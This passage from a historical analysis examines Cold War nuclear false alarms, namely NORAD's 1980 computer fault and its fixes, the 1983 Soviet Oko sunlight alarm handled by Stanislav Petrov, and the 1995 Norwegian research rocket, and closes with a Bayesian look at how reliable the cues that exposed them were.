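The June alarm fits Gates's story better than the November one. It began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington and lasted half an hour, while the November alarm was over in six to eight minutes, which leaves little time for three calls. NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979), a summary of a contemporary news report, puts the November alert in the "morning", which could mean 3 a.m. but would be an odd way to describe it. The missile counts are stronger evidence. SAC's screen on 3 June showed 200 missiles and then 2,020, a total of 2,220, which is very close to the figure in Gates's story.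 SAC's crews were also starting their engines that night, whereas Brown denied any such alert in November. The Archive's later headlines quote Odom on the Pentagon's conference call of 3 June: "I Monitored the Call Last Night – Eerie".

Gates, or Brzezinski in telling him, probably attributed the cause of the November alarm to the one that occurred on the June night. Odom's four o'clock call about the Mt. Hebo radar in October 1979 would have made the incidents even easier to confuse. The evidence for the call Gates describes is still a second-hand memory, published 16 years later.

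### Three reasons for disbelief

Air Force personnel told Hart and Goldwater's investigators that all the command posts had concluded within minutes on 3 June that the data were wrong. They gave three reasons:

1. The sensors had not detected any missiles.
2. The display did not follow the logical sequence of a missile attack.
3. The command posts were receiving significantly different numbers.

Only the first of these reasons would have helped much in November, because a well-designed test scenario follows a plausible sequence and the same simulated attack had appeared at every post. The second and third helped in June because a failing chip produces random errors, which rarely add up to a coherent attack.

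The second reason depends on the order in which the sensors should report. Satellites should see a launch first, then Pave Paws should detect any submarine missiles, then BMEWS any intercontinental ones. The PARCS radar should report last, as the missiles near their targets. *Daily Report Item* (Odom, 1978) describes an earlier use of this reasoning. When a computer error at PARCS produced a warning on 21 June 1978, officers thought an attack very unlikely from the start, because the sensors that should have reported before PARCS had not. The warning of 3 June 1980 failed the same test, since it showed 220 missiles landing that no one had seen launch. However, a real attack would also lack the first reports if the enemy had already disabled the satellites.

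After 6 June, NORAD switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software, and Brown assured Carter that all the command centers would now receive the same information. This was sensible, but any error in the backup would appear at every center at once, as the simulated attack had, so comparing the centers' numbers would not reveal it.

The lack of sensor detections is the strongest of the three reasons, though it also depends on some luck. Wright points out that the radars might have detected unrelated missile launches at the time of the November alarm. Such a coincidence was plausible, since the Soviet submarine exercise caused a separate threat assessment conference on 15 March 1980, nine days after the operator in Australia set the wrong switch.

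### The repairs

After 3 June, NORAD's engineers installed a program to recognize the error and interrupt the message. They then ran the computers in the same configuration to try to reproduce the fault, and succeeded on the afternoon of 6 June. The program did not immediately catch the bad data, and SAC again sent its crews to start their engines, although Odom wrote in a White House memorandum that day that the data were "almost identical" to those of 3 June. NORAD declared almost at once that it had no confidence in the displays, but SAC took 17 minutes to end its alert.

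NORAD later redesigned its line tests, replacing blank attack warnings with ordinary communications test messages so that a wrong digit could no longer turn a test into an attack warning. It also installed a display of what it was sending to the other posts and an alarm that sounded whenever a real warning message went out.

Engineers also added a cyclic redundancy check, in which the sender calculates a short number from a message's contents and attaches it to the message. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the results differ. This catches errors that arise after the sender's calculation, but it would miss a fault like that of 3 June if the chip had changed the digits before the sender calculated the number. New programs covered that gap by tracing each message through its preparation and checking that the output matched the input.

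To keep test data out of the live warning system, NORAD got separate computers at an offsite test facility in Colorado Springs. GAO put the facility's cost at $16 million. It was a working equivalent of the system in Cheyenne Mountain, so programmers no longer had to test on the live one. It began operating in September 1980, more than ten months after the first false attack warning.

The procedures for officers also changed. SAC's duty officer previously had orders to alert the bomber force at any indication of an attack, but now had to compare NORAD's warning with data directly from the sensors under most conditions. In June, the Joint Chiefs of Staff went further and ordered commanders not to raise their forces' readiness on computer-generated warnings unless direct sensor data confirmed them. Voice Tell, an open telephone line between the command posts, let officers override a false display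 by talking to each other.

A rule like this protects against both the realistic simulation and the random digits because it does not depend on what the false attack looks like. Its drawbacks are delay and the risk of holding bombers on the ground when the direct lines have failed and the attack is real. SAC's direct lines also did not include the BMEWS radars, which sent data only to NORAD, so SAC could not check the "2,020 missiles" against the radars that had supposedly detected them. It could only note that the satellites had detected no launches.

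### A real attack after stray data

Brown told Carter in June that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms "cause a real alarm to be ignored". Hart and Goldwater found "an air of confusion" at the command posts on 3 June even after the staff had decided that the data were wrong. They asked whether the controllers could have handled a real attack that began while stray data were in the system. That question applies whether the data got there by accident or an enemy planted them.

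On 3 June, 32 minutes passed between the first false display and the end of the threat assessment conference, slightly longer than an intercontinental missile takes to reach its target. A real launch during that time should have appeared on the satellites' direct lines, where the officers had just looked for one. But they would have had to notice it during a conference about a false attack, and persuade colleagues who had already concluded that the warnings were false.

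Hart and Goldwater thought checklists would be very useful under that kind of pressure. But they doubted anyone could write one for every scenario, and questioned whether the controllers' training had taught them when to set the checklist aside.

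## Why did sunlight on clouds look like missile launches in 1983?

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite probably detected real infrared light from sunlight on clouds over the United States, and a computer outside Moscow classified it as five missile launches. The Soviet designers knew that sunlight could cause false alarms and had chosen the satellites' orbits partly to prevent them. In the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980, officers could check data straight from the satellites and see that nobody had launched anything, but the Soviet false alarm came from the satellite data.

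### A view along the edge of the Earth

The satellites belonged to a system called Oko, Russian for "eye". According to Podvig, in *Russian Early-Warning System*, each one circled the Earth twice a day on a long ellipse, between about 600 km and 39,700 km above the surface. A satellite moves slowly near the top of such an orbit, so each Oko satellite spent hours of every day high over Europe, facing the American missile fields. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) gives a high point of roughly 32,000 km, but the larger figure is better because an orbit that reached only 32,000 km would take less than ten hours, and both works give about twelve.

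The satellite had a grazing view from over Europe, seeing the missile fields almost edge-on, near the rim of the Earth's disc. A climbing missile soon rose above the rim, where its hot plume stood out against black space. American satellites looked down on the Earth and had to detect plumes against land, sea and cloud. Podvig calculates that an Oko satellite would see a plume against space as long as the satellite was no more than about 12 degrees above the horizon, as seen from the point where the missile's motor burned out. Each satellite met that condition for about six hours a day. The system therefore needed at least four satellites to watch continuously, and its designers planned for nine.

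The choice of infrared band gave further protection against reflected sunlight. Forden and colleagues believe the sensors used a band at 2.7 or 4.3 micrometers. Water vapor and carbon dioxide, the main exhaust gases of American missiles, radiate strongly there when hot. The same gases in cold air absorb most sunlight at those wavelengths as it travels down to the ground or a low cloud and reflects back up. A grazing view lengthens the return path through the air, which increases the absorption.

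But the air also hides a missile's plume until it reaches a height of 10 to 15 km at a wavelength of 2.7 micrometers, or 30 to 40 km at 4.3 micrometers. The designers gave up seeing the first minute or so of a missile's flight in exchange for fewer false alarms.

They also wanted several satellites to watch the same area at once. Podvig considers this a more important reason for having nine satellites than the need for spares, because direct sunlight or reflections from clouds were unlikely to blind all of them at the same time.

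### The line-up on 26 September

Shortly after midnight in Moscow, the satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was just reaching the highest point of its orbit. In the reconstruction by Forden and colleagues, Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana was directly between the satellite and the sun when the alarm sounded. They suppose there were scattered high clouds above the base. Clouds normally scatter sunlight in every direction, but the researchers argue that the angles near the equinox allowed clouds to act as mirrors and send much more of it towards the satellite. High clouds also have little air above them to absorb the reflection.

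The authors call this a "guess" and offer no weather record showing that the clouds were there. If they are right about the clouds, the physics suggests that the 2.7-micrometer band was in use. The highest ordinary clouds reach roughly the height at which a plume first becomes visible at 2.7 micrometers, but at 4.3 micrometers the air would have hidden them almost completely.

Sunlight on clouds is a reasonable explanation for the alarm, but the exact line-up of the sun, satellite and base is doubtful. Montana is ten hours behind Moscow, so it was a little after two in the afternoon at Malmstrom, and the sun was about 40 degrees above the horizon. Seen from the base, a satellite with a grazing view is close to the horizon. A line from it through Malmstrom would therefore point near the opposite horizon, far below the sun, and could meet the sun only around dawn or dusk. A level mirror reflects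 light at the angle at which it arrives, so it would have sent the beam well above the satellite. Tilted surfaces within the cloud, or ordinary scattering from a very bright cloud, might still have sent sunlight to the satellite.

The equinox alone cannot explain the false alarm. Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* suggests that this may have been the first such alignment since the system became operational in 1982. But the satellites had already watched the missile fields through the equinoxes of September 1982 and March 1983, apparently without a comparable alarm. The false alarm must also have required something rarer, such as clouds in the right place.

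The Soviet Union also seems to have been watching the American missile fields from a single angle that night, without the usual overlap between satellites. If Podvig's list of launches and estimated lifetimes is right, seven satellites were working on 26 September, in six of the nine planned orbits. The orbits on either side of Cosmos 1382's were empty, and a satellite launched in July to fill one of them had failed to reach its working orbit. Satellites in neighboring orbits reached their high points over Europe 2 hours and 40 minutes apart, so the nearest working ones reached theirs more than five hours before and after Cosmos 1382. Each had six hours of useful viewing, so neither could have been in position when Cosmos 1382 was at its highest.

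### What the Russian officers recalled

Several of the Soviet officers involved recall the alarm in a memorial volume compiled by Поздеев (2019), *Зона ответственности* (Pozdeev, *Zone of Responsibility*). The officers disagree on almost everything except that the warning was false. Yuri Votintsev commanded the Soviet missile and space defense forces, Nikolai Sobinov commanded the unit that ran the satellites, and Yevgeny Gavrilin represented the defense ministry's procurement side on the inquiry.

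| | Votintsev | Sobinov | Gavrilin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | July 1983 | night of 25–26 September | not given |
| Warning | mass launch | single launches | highest level of danger |
| Cause | software not ready for high solar activity | not given | the view crossing the line between day and night |
| How far it went | stopped at the satellite command post | reached the warning system's headquarters | stayed inside the warning system |

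Sobinov is probably right about the date and the number of missiles. He had just taken command and remembered the alarm as the occasion of his first meeting with Votintsev in that post. His account of "single launches" also matches what the duty officer later described.

None of the three mentions clouds. Gavrilin compared the effect to driving out of a dim tunnel into daylight, when the driver briefly sees nothing. He wanted the engineers to collect statistics on such crossings and "teach" the programs to allow for them. The time of day is also a problem for his explanation, because the line between day and night was then over the Atlantic, not Montana, though it might still have been within the satellite's wider field of view. Podvig's own summary is that the software could not cope properly with reflections of the sun, which is vaguer than either theory but probably less likely to be wrong.

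The investigators had no wreckage to examine and had to rely on whatever telemetry had survived. Gavrilin describes three days and nights of argument in a smoke-filled room near the control center. Votintsev's side blamed the equipment and software, while the designers' representatives blamed the crew. Gavrilin argued for the day–night explanation until Votintsev reluctantly agreed, and they adjusted the wording before signing.

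The designers had anticipated sunlight to some extent, since they planned the orbit, the infrared band and the overlap with it in mind. But elsewhere in the volume Votintsev says that engineers did not yet fully understand solar flares or the crossing between light and shadow. They also had little experience of watching the operational missile fields. Until early 1981, according to Podvig, the satellites' orbits lay further west, where they could probably watch test launches from California but could not see those fields. By 1983, the software had to recognize an attack from places that the system had observed for only about two and a half years.

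### Five launches and the highest reliability

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the officer on duty at the control center, Serpukhov-15. He was an engineer who normally served as deputy head of the department for the system's algorithms and programs. According to Chatham House, a London research institute, he was covering for a sick colleague and had spent several weeks debugging the main computer.

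An alarm sounded and the computer reported one launch, then another, and eventually five. Petrov later said that he had "legs of cotton". According to the Sun Journal, 80 technicians and 40 officers jumped up to look at his post on a mezzanine above the control room, and he shouted into an intercom for them to sit down.

The computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating, so the program could evidently assign that rating to an input it had misclassified. Chatham House reports that the rating increased Petrov's doubts, because he thought the system could not technically reach it under the conditions at the time. A less experienced officer might have taken the rating as a reason to believe the warning.

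Chatham House also says that Petrov checked other Oko satellites and found that their readings agreed. That is hard to reconcile with Podvig's list, which shows no other satellite in position. Perhaps Petrov was looking at several stages of processing for the same satellite's data, or perhaps the story changed in retelling.

### Petrov's reasons

Petrov's best-known reason for doubting the alarm was the small number of missiles. His training had told him to expect a massive American strike, and Forden quotes him as saying that "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles". Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016) reports that he later called this his main reason. It depended on luck, since the number of launches on the screen was presumably determined by how many clouds were bright enough. Forden points out that if the sunlight had produced hundreds of apparent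 launches, the Soviet Union might have fired its missiles by mistake. If Votintsev's description of a "mass launch" were accurate, Petrov could not have had this reason.

Petrov also distrusted the system, with some cause. Only seven of the first 13 Oko satellites had worked for more than 100 days. The early ones carried explosives that went off if the satellite lost contact with the ground, which destroyed 11 of the first 31. Breakdowns are different from false alarms, but Petrov also knew the software and believed the authorities had rushed the system into service.

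The third reason, that ground radar had detected nothing, appears in RFE/RL's account and many others, but it cannot have helped Petrov at first. Soviet radars, like American ones, could give at most about 15 minutes' warning, so a missile from Montana would have been flying for 10 to 15 minutes before it rose above a radar's horizon. Petrov told the Russian news agency TASS that he called his commanders after two minutes to say the alarm was false. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, drawing on his interview with the Washington Post, puts his decision at less than five minutes. At either point, the radars would have detected nothing even in a real attack. The lack of radar detections became evidence of a false alarm only later, after real missiles would have risen above the horizon.

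Petrov told the Post of a "funny feeling in my gut", and Peace Magazine says that he judged "largely on a guess". According to Chatham House, he later put the odds of a real attack at "50/50". He could believe that and still report a false alarm, because he had to tell his superiors one thing or the other. But these accounts do count against the retellings in which he confidently recognized the error. His reasons may have been stronger or weaker evidence than they felt to him.

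Petrov's accounts differ most on the satellite's visible-light channel. Besides its main infrared telescope, each Oko satellite had smaller telescopes that gave operators a wide view of the Earth in visible and infrared light. PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), a hostile Russian review of his interviews, notes that in some he said he was forbidden to use what the operators at these monitors told him, while in others he said their failure to confirm the launches helped him decide. Chatham House writes that poor weather prevented visual confirmation, which would mean the operators could not tell either way. Sobinov mentions only that Petrov took the crew's reports into account. No operator's own account seems to be public.

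Even a clear report from the telescopes would have been a limited independent check. They were on the same satellite and pointed in the same direction, and a cloud reflecting sunlight is also bright in visible light. Their main advantage was that a person was looking at the picture and might have recognized a cloud.

### What Petrov could decide

Petrov could not launch anything. He reported to the headquarters of the warning system, which reported to the general staff, which would have consulted the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov. PIR Center argues that analyzing the alarm was not his job and that the rules required him to pass it up for others to check. Sobinov says that Petrov and his crew followed their instructions. Forden and colleagues, however, describe his center as responsible for validating satellite warnings before forwarding them, which would make his judgment part of the procedure.

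Sources also disagree about what was sent out of the building without Petrov's involvement. Peace Magazine says that an alert had already gone automatically to the general staff. Forden and colleagues consider this possible, because Petrov recalled the staff calling him for information. Forden's separate account says that Petrov refused to pass the alert to his superiors. *Soviet / Russian False Alarms*, an unsourced list on the GlobalSecurity website, agrees with Sobinov that the data reached the warning system's headquarters, but says that no false warning went from there to the country's command posts. Sobinov's version is the most plausible, but he and his colleagues had a reason to say that their own organization had contained the mistake.

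Vasily Lata, a retired general quoted by PIR Center, says that the satellites were still undergoing trials and not yet connected to the control of nuclear forces. Podvig and Votintsev say that the system went on combat duty in 1982. These accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because a system can be on duty without having its commanders' full trust.

Chatham House thinks the worst immediate result of a confirmed warning would have been a "preliminary command", which prepared the forces to receive a launch order. It says Soviet policy was probably to launch only once an attack was under way, not on warning alone. If so, there were several more chances to catch the error. But the alarm came less than four weeks after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and Soviet leaders already feared an American first strike. Nobody knows how they would have treated a warning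 the duty officer had confirmed.

### A second viewing angle

In March 1984, the Soviet Union launched Cosmos 1546, an Oko satellite of the same type, into a geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above one point on the equator. From over the Atlantic, at 24 degrees west, it had the same grazing view of the missile fields, but from almost due east of Montana instead of from the northeast. Sunlight that reflects off a cloud towards one satellite will usually miss the other, so a launch signal from only one of them is suspect. The new satellite also stayed in position, unlike the satellites in long elliptical orbits.

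This launch came only six months after the alarm, which Forden and colleagues take as a sign that their reconstruction is right. The satellite was a real remedy for glare, but it was planned before the alarm, so the timing is weaker evidence than it seems. Podvig records that the Soviet Union had tried one of these satellites in geostationary orbit in 1975, and that the Soviet application to the International Telecommunication Union gave 1982 as the planned start for this position.

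Forden and colleagues also write that, with two such different angles, at least one view would "certainly" be free of reflections at any moment. Podvig is more cautious in his later study, noting that direct sunlight and reflections off clouds could blind the geostationary satellite too. The Soviet Union had reserved a matching position on the far side of the United States, so that when one satellite had the sun behind the missile fields, the other would be facing away from the sun. A satellite there would have needed a new control station in the Far East, and by 2002 no satellite had ever occupied any of the Pacific positions.

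## Why did a research rocket look like a submarine missile in 1995?

The Oko satellites watched missile fields on land, so Russia depended on radar to detect a missile fired from a submarine in the Atlantic. Early on 25 January 1995, Russian radars picked up a rocket climbing from Andøya, an island off the northwest coast of Norway. American and Norwegian scientists had launched it to study the northern lights, and Norway had sent out a notice of the launch five weeks earlier. On the radar, it looked like a Trident, the nuclear missile that American submarines carry.

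Russia has never published an official account of what its officers saw. The best explanation of the radar picture is a reconstruction by Forden and colleagues, who compared the rocket's flight path with those of two versions of the Trident.

### What the radar could see

The rocket was a Black Brant XII, a sounding rocket, which carries instruments above the atmosphere and falls back without going into orbit. Its four stages fired one after another. The radars could not resolve its shape, so the operators judged it by its speed, its altitude and the pieces that came off it.

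The curve of the Earth hid the first part of the flight. Chatham House names the radar as Olenegorsk, in the Russian Arctic, which is about 730 km from Andøya. At a distance *d* along the ground, an object comes into a straight line of sight only above the height

h = R × (1/cos(d/R) − 1)

where *R* is the Earth's radius, 6,371 km, and the angle *d/R* is in radians. For 730 km, that gives about 42 km. The atmosphere bends radar waves slightly downward, which lowers the figure, but a radar that does not search right down to the horizon would pick the rocket up later.

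In the reconstruction, the rocket's first three stages all burned out below the radar's horizon. The first two never came into view, but the third was moving fast enough to coast up into sight behind the fourth, which was by then firing. The operators therefore could not tell that the rocket had four stages. The two they saw looked like the first and second stages of a Trident, whose discarded first stage trails behind the missile at a similar distance and speed. The fourth stage then climbed at about the speed and altitude of a Trident's second stage, and the rocket ejected its nosecone at about the point where a Trident ejects its own.

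Forden and colleagues call these coincidences "uncanny" and think the radars' computers would almost certainly raise an alarm at this combination. That is a reasonable inference, but they had no access to the Russian software. The coincidences are perhaps less uncanny than they seem. A nosecone protects the payload from the air and is dead weight above the atmosphere, so large rockets tend to drop theirs at similar heights. Speed and altitude are also not independent, since a rocket that coasts to a great height has to be moving fast when its motor burns out. A program that counted the trailing stage, the speed, the altitude and the nosecone as four separate confirmations would have greatly overestimated the likelihood of a missile.

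The radar track was therefore an in-distribution input for a system built to find Trident missiles, although its source was new. In 1979, a dead rocket body had caused a similar error at the Mt. Hebo radar because it moved like a missile. The Black Brant XII also dropped stages as a missile does.

### Why a rocket flying away from Russia was worrying

While a rocket's motor is burning, nobody can be sure where it will land. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nuclear Close Calls* (2018) quotes General Anatoly Sokolov of the Russian warning system as saying that this rocket could have flown 3,500 km on the best trajectory for distance. He gave that as the distance to Moscow, but Moscow is only about 1,850 km from Andøya, well within that range.

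This uncertainty should have been brief. According to RealClearHistory's *An Almost Nuclear War By Accident* (2018), the fourth stage sent the payload nearly straight up and burned out 93 seconds after launch. The rocket then coasted, and a radar could calculate that it was heading north, away from Russia.

A Trident could be part of an attack without flying towards Russia. A nuclear explosion high above the Earth can disturb the upper atmosphere enough to block radar. Forden and colleagues point out that the rocket flew directly across the path that missiles from the main American Minuteman fields would take to Moscow. A Trident with several warheads could have set off a pattern of explosions there, and Russia could not then have used its radars to count the missiles coming behind the explosions.

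Russian writers describe the same fear. A 2014 article from the military newspaper Krasnaya Zvezda, included in Russia Matters' collection *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020), says that planners saw a single high-altitude explosion as one way an American attack might begin. (The article credits the crew of another radar, at Pechora, so more than one station may have tracked the rocket.) Chatham House says the Russians also considered an attack on the Kola Peninsula, the base for many of their nuclear submarines.

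They had little time to choose between these possibilities. Forden and colleagues estimate that a Trident fired from the Atlantic could destroy Moscow less than ten minutes after a radar first detected it. Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, says in the PBS Frontline interview *bruce blair* that Russian procedures allowed ten minutes to detect an attack, assess it and decide whether to retaliate.

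### What Norway's notice contained

The Norwegian foreign ministry dated its notice 21 December 1994 and addressed it to the heads of foreign missions in Oslo. It announced an "international scientific rocket campaign" with three launches, one of a Black Brant XII and two of small weather rockets called Vipers. It also gave coordinates for the launcher and for each predicted impact area, from which the distances below follow:

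| Object | Predicted impact area | Distance from the launcher |
|---|---|---|
| Black Brant XII, first stage | sector 0.7 nautical miles long | up to 1.3 km |
| Black Brant XII, second stage | circle, radius 2.5 nautical miles | about 14 km |
| Black Brant XII, third stage | ellipse, 68 by 45 nautical miles | about 460 km |
| Black Brant XII, fourth stage | ellipse, 325 by 245 nautical miles | about 1,820 km |
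| Vipers, final impact | circle, radius 25 nautical miles | about 100 km |

These figures fit the reconstruction. A second stage that lands 14 km away probably never rose above a radar horizon at 42 km, but a third stage that lands 460 km away on a steep path must have climbed far above it. The fourth stage was due to come down at more than 85 degrees north, roughly 600 km beyond Spitsbergen, although most accounts put the landing near that island. The planned landing point was about as far from Andøya as Moscow is, but in a different direction.

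A reader had to plot the coordinates to discover this. The notice omitted the rocket's size, its peak altitude of about 1,450 km, and the fact that Andøya had never launched anything so large. It also gave no launch time, because the scientists were waiting for the right conditions. The flight would last about 24 minutes, and it could begin at any time between five in the morning and noon on any day from 15 January to 10 February, a total of 189 hours.

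The note told the embassies that no reply was necessary, so Norway would not have known if the note had gone astray. The Soviet Union and the United States had agreed in 1988 to notify each other of ballistic missile launches, but Chatham House notes that the agreement did not cover a scientific rocket. Norway and Russia had no launch-notification channel of their own.

### Lost or filed as routine

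The usual explanation is that the notice never reached the radar crews. Alexander Pikayev, a Russian arms control expert interviewed in PBS Frontline's *alexander pikayev*, said it was lost between the foreign and defense ministries, or inside the defense ministry. An unnamed Russian general blamed the notice's wording, which asked that "seagoing traffic" be aware of the impact areas. He said foreign ministry officials took this literally and told sailors but not the military.

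US Senator Pat Roberts said that the letter "got lost in the mail", but this is less likely. *'Somebody perhaps decided to test us'* (McKevitt, 2026) reports that five days after the launch, a Russian foreign ministry spokesman said the Norwegians had followed normal procedure. He would be unlikely to say this if his ministry believed that no notice had come.

Norwegian archives support the claim that Norway gave notice. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer collected Norwegian archival sources on the incident for a classroom simulation by the Oslo Nuclear Project. According to the project's summary, Norway had notified the Russian authorities and was shocked when Russian media reported that the military had shot down a missile. The summary does not trace how the notice moved through Moscow, and Norwegian files may not show this. Kolbjørn Adolfsen, a Norwegian scientist at the range, told reporters that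 a message had gone out on 14 December, a week before the date on the letter. Perhaps he was remembering when the range asked the ministry to send the letter.

The second explanation is that the letter arrived and somebody registered it, but nobody noticed that this rocket was different. Scientists had launched 607 rockets from Andøya since 1962, so an officer who received another notice from the range had good reason to expect another harmless launch. Two of the three rockets covered by the notice were small. The only signs of anything new were the words "four stage configuration" and a set of coordinates near the North Pole, in a document that was mostly about areas ships should avoid.

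The earlier launches were good evidence that Andøya's rockets were harmless, but they gave little indication of how a much larger rocket would look on a radar built to find Tridents, since the smaller ones had presumably never looked like missiles. An officer relying on those launches would see no need to warn the radar crews or ask an engineer how the new rocket would appear. Even a crew that had read the notice could have been misled, because they would have expected a small rocket. When something that moved like a Trident came over the horizon, they might well have concluded that it was not the rocket in the notice.

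More testimony supports the first explanation, while the second is an inference from the notice's text and the launch record. They could both be true, since a clerk who thinks a notice is routine has little reason to hurry it to another ministry. Better delivery would fix the first failure, but fixing the second would require somebody to compare the planned flight with earlier ones, or a notice that a computer could match against the radar track.

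The duty officers had no usable notice of the launch, so they followed their instructions. Nikolay Devyanin, a specialist on the warning system, recalled that they had no time to ask for advice and did not want to be scapegoats for "another Rust". Mathias Rust was the West German teenager who flew a light aircraft through Soviet air defenses in 1987 and landed beside the Kremlin. After his flight, the officers had a strong reason to fear missing a real threat more than raising a false alarm.

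### How the alarm ended

The tracked path ruled out a strike on Moscow. According to a 1997 Izvestia article quoted by Russia Matters, an officer at the warning station said the rocket was heading towards Spitsbergen and therefore required no extraordinary action.

The rocket's path alone could not rule out an attempt to blind the radars, but satellite data could make one very unlikely. Chatham House reports that two Oko satellites, Cosmos 2217 and Cosmos 2261, were covering the American missile fields. Forden and colleagues argue that Russia's leaders therefore almost certainly knew that no land-based missiles were in flight. The lack of detected launches was strong evidence against such an attack because missiles from the United States take 10 to 15 minutes to come into a Russian radar's view. An attacker who wanted to hide a salvo behind high-altitude explosions would probably have launched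 the salvo first, and the satellites should have detected it within minutes.

They could not give the same assurance about other Tridents, and no radar covered the submarines' route from the Pacific. Forden and colleagues suggest that this is why the Russians reportedly kept tracking the rocket for about ten minutes, until it was near its highest point, before ending the alert.

A more dramatic timeline appears in PBS Frontline's *a close call*. In that version, commanders waited four minutes for a launch order, and the objects fell into the sea eight minutes after the alarm. The second part is physically impossible. Even if gravity were as strong at 1,450 km as it is on the ground, the fall alone would take

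t = √(2h/g) = √(2 × 1,450,000 / 9.8) ≈ 544 seconds

or about nine minutes, and gravity is weaker at that height. Eight minutes after the alarm, the rocket was probably still going up.

Norway's launch window had closed at 11:00 GMT, so the rocket had been down for hours before journalists heard of it and the public scare began. McKevitt describes "just over an hour" of alarm, which began at 13:46 GMT when reports quoted the news agency Interfax as saying that Russia had shot down a missile. Interfax corrected the story at 14:52.

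### How dangerous it was

In a 1999 book, former CIA officer Peter Pry called the incident "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age" on the grounds that no leader had ever before opened a nuclear briefcase in response to an apparent threat. The briefcase, which Russians call the Cheget, is a communications terminal that displays warning data and links the president with the defense minister and the chief of the general staff, but according to Pikayev it has no red button.

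Pry's argument therefore depends heavily on whether Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, used the briefcase that morning. Yeltsin said the next day that he had used it "yesterday" for the first time and that "we tracked the path of this rocket from beginning to end". But Podvig told Russia Matters in 2020 that the alarm was "highly unlikely" to have reached Yeltsin. He found it "quite plausible" that officials had staged the briefcase scene for Yeltsin the day after the launch, and rated the danger of the incident 3 out of 10.

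Podvig previously thought otherwise. In their 2000 reconstruction, he, Forden and Theodore Postol wrote that Yeltsin was directly involved in assessing the alarm. In *Reducing the risk of accidental launch* (2005), Podvig still wrote that the alarm seemed to have gone "all the way up the chain of command". He now disagrees with Postol, who repeated in Common Dreams' *How a Nuclear Near-Miss in '95 Would Be a Disaster Today* (2015) that the military had called Yeltsin and kept him informed until the rocket passed its peak.

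The theory that the scene was staged has some support. If officials showed Yeltsin a recording, he could have watched the flight "from beginning to end", whereas in a real alarm he would have missed the start. But people often use such phrases loosely, and the theory requires that Yeltsin gave the wrong day, intentionally or not. He also had a motive to exaggerate. The war in Chechnya was going badly, and within two days the newspaper Kommersant suggested that he had mentioned the briefcase to remind the West of Russia's power. The forces that ran the warning system had a motive too, because they were trying to avoid a takeover by the Strategic Missile Forces and wanted to look useful.

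People outside the Kremlin also had reasons to stress one side or the other. Blair (1997) used the incident to argue against keeping missiles ready for immediate launch. Russian officials, who disliked suggestions that their system had failed, said it had worked. Vladimir Dvorkin, who directed a defense ministry research institute, saw no danger, "none at all".

Accounts differ less on what the forces did. Blair said that Moscow sent the strategic forces some preliminary orders to raise their readiness, but that mobile missiles stayed in their garages and crews did not load warheads onto bombers. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, believed the alarm reached the briefcase but reportedly not the launch crews. James Woolsey, a former CIA director, described "not a full strategic alert" but "a greater degree of strategic inquisitiveness". Ashton Carter, then a senior Pentagon official,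 said in PBS Frontline's *how close did we come?* that the situation was less dangerous than many had inferred.

Podvig's low rating fits this evidence better than Pry's superlative. Whether or not Yeltsin opened the briefcase, he was dealing with one rocket flying away from Russia. Podvig says Russia's system was not designed to launch in response to a single missile, and that its standard procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on Russian territory. Pikayev also ruled out a launch in this case, but he thought five missiles heading towards Russia could have led to a mistake.

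The reassurance applies mainly to peacetime. In his 2005 paper, Podvig wrote that launching on warning would become the main option in a serious crisis, when commanders already had other reasons to expect an attack. Blair likewise thought the risk could have been "very high" in a different political situation. Podvig said the same limit might apply to a joint center where American and Russian officers would share warning data, an idea their governments took up in 1998. He wrote that the center would probably have helped in January 1995, but that in a crisis each side would have reason to doubt the other's data.

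## Which cues exposed the false warnings, and how reliable are they?

Accounts of the false warnings mention five kinds of cue: the input was physically implausible, it disagreed with other sensors, its provenance (its source or its route to the screen) looked wrong, the apparent attack made no strategic sense, or the context (knowledge from outside the sensor data) made an attack unlikely. In the table, "recorded" marks cues that official documents or histories describe people using, and "later" marks cues that rest on interviews, memoirs or reconstructions.

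| Incident | Physical implausibility | Other sensors | Provenance | Attack pattern | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon, 1960 | Recorded: no predicted impacts. Later: wrong speeds and angles | Later: no confirmation from two stations (neither yet operating) | None | None | Later: Khrushchev in New York |
| Test data, 1979 | None | Recorded: satellites and radars had detected nothing | None | None | None |
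| Faulty chip, 1980 | Recorded: illogical sequence | Recorded: no detections | Recorded: different numbers at different posts | None | None |
| Sunlight, 1983 | None | Later: no radar or visual confirmation | Later: unreliable new system, suspiciously high rating | Later: only five missiles, from one base | None |
| Rocket, 1995 | Later: path leading away from Russia | Later: satellites saw no launches | None | Later: a single missile | Norway's notice, sent but not used |

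Every strategic or contextual cue in the table comes from a later account, including the two most famous, Khrushchev's visit and the five missiles. This may reflect who kept records more than how people think. All the "recorded" entries are American. According to Chatham House, the Soviet Union kept the 1983 alarm secret until Votintsev mentioned it in his memoirs in the 1990s, so Petrov's reasons survive mainly in interviews. An American officer writing up an alarm would also tend to list the checks the procedures required, whether or not the political situation had influenced him.

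Physical cues are much better at ruling out a missile than at confirming one. A track with no impact point is unlikely to be a missile, but the radar at Mt. Hebo reported both a launch point and an impact point for a harmless rocket body.

### How far a cue should move the odds

Bayes' rule gives the weight that a piece of evidence deserves. In its odds form it is

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

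where the likelihood ratio is now P(evidence | attack) / P(evidence | false alarm).

Before anyone weighs the evidence, the odds that a warning is real depend on the base rate, or how often attacks really occur. Suppose that in calm times a surprise attack would come once in 1,000 years, while a serious false warning comes once a year, the rate Marsh took from NORAD's threat assessment conferences. If the system never misses an attack, the odds that a warning is real are 1 to 1,000. The attack rate is invented because nobody knows the real one, but the example shows how a system that gives no false warning on 364 days out of 365 can still be wrong almost every time it warns.

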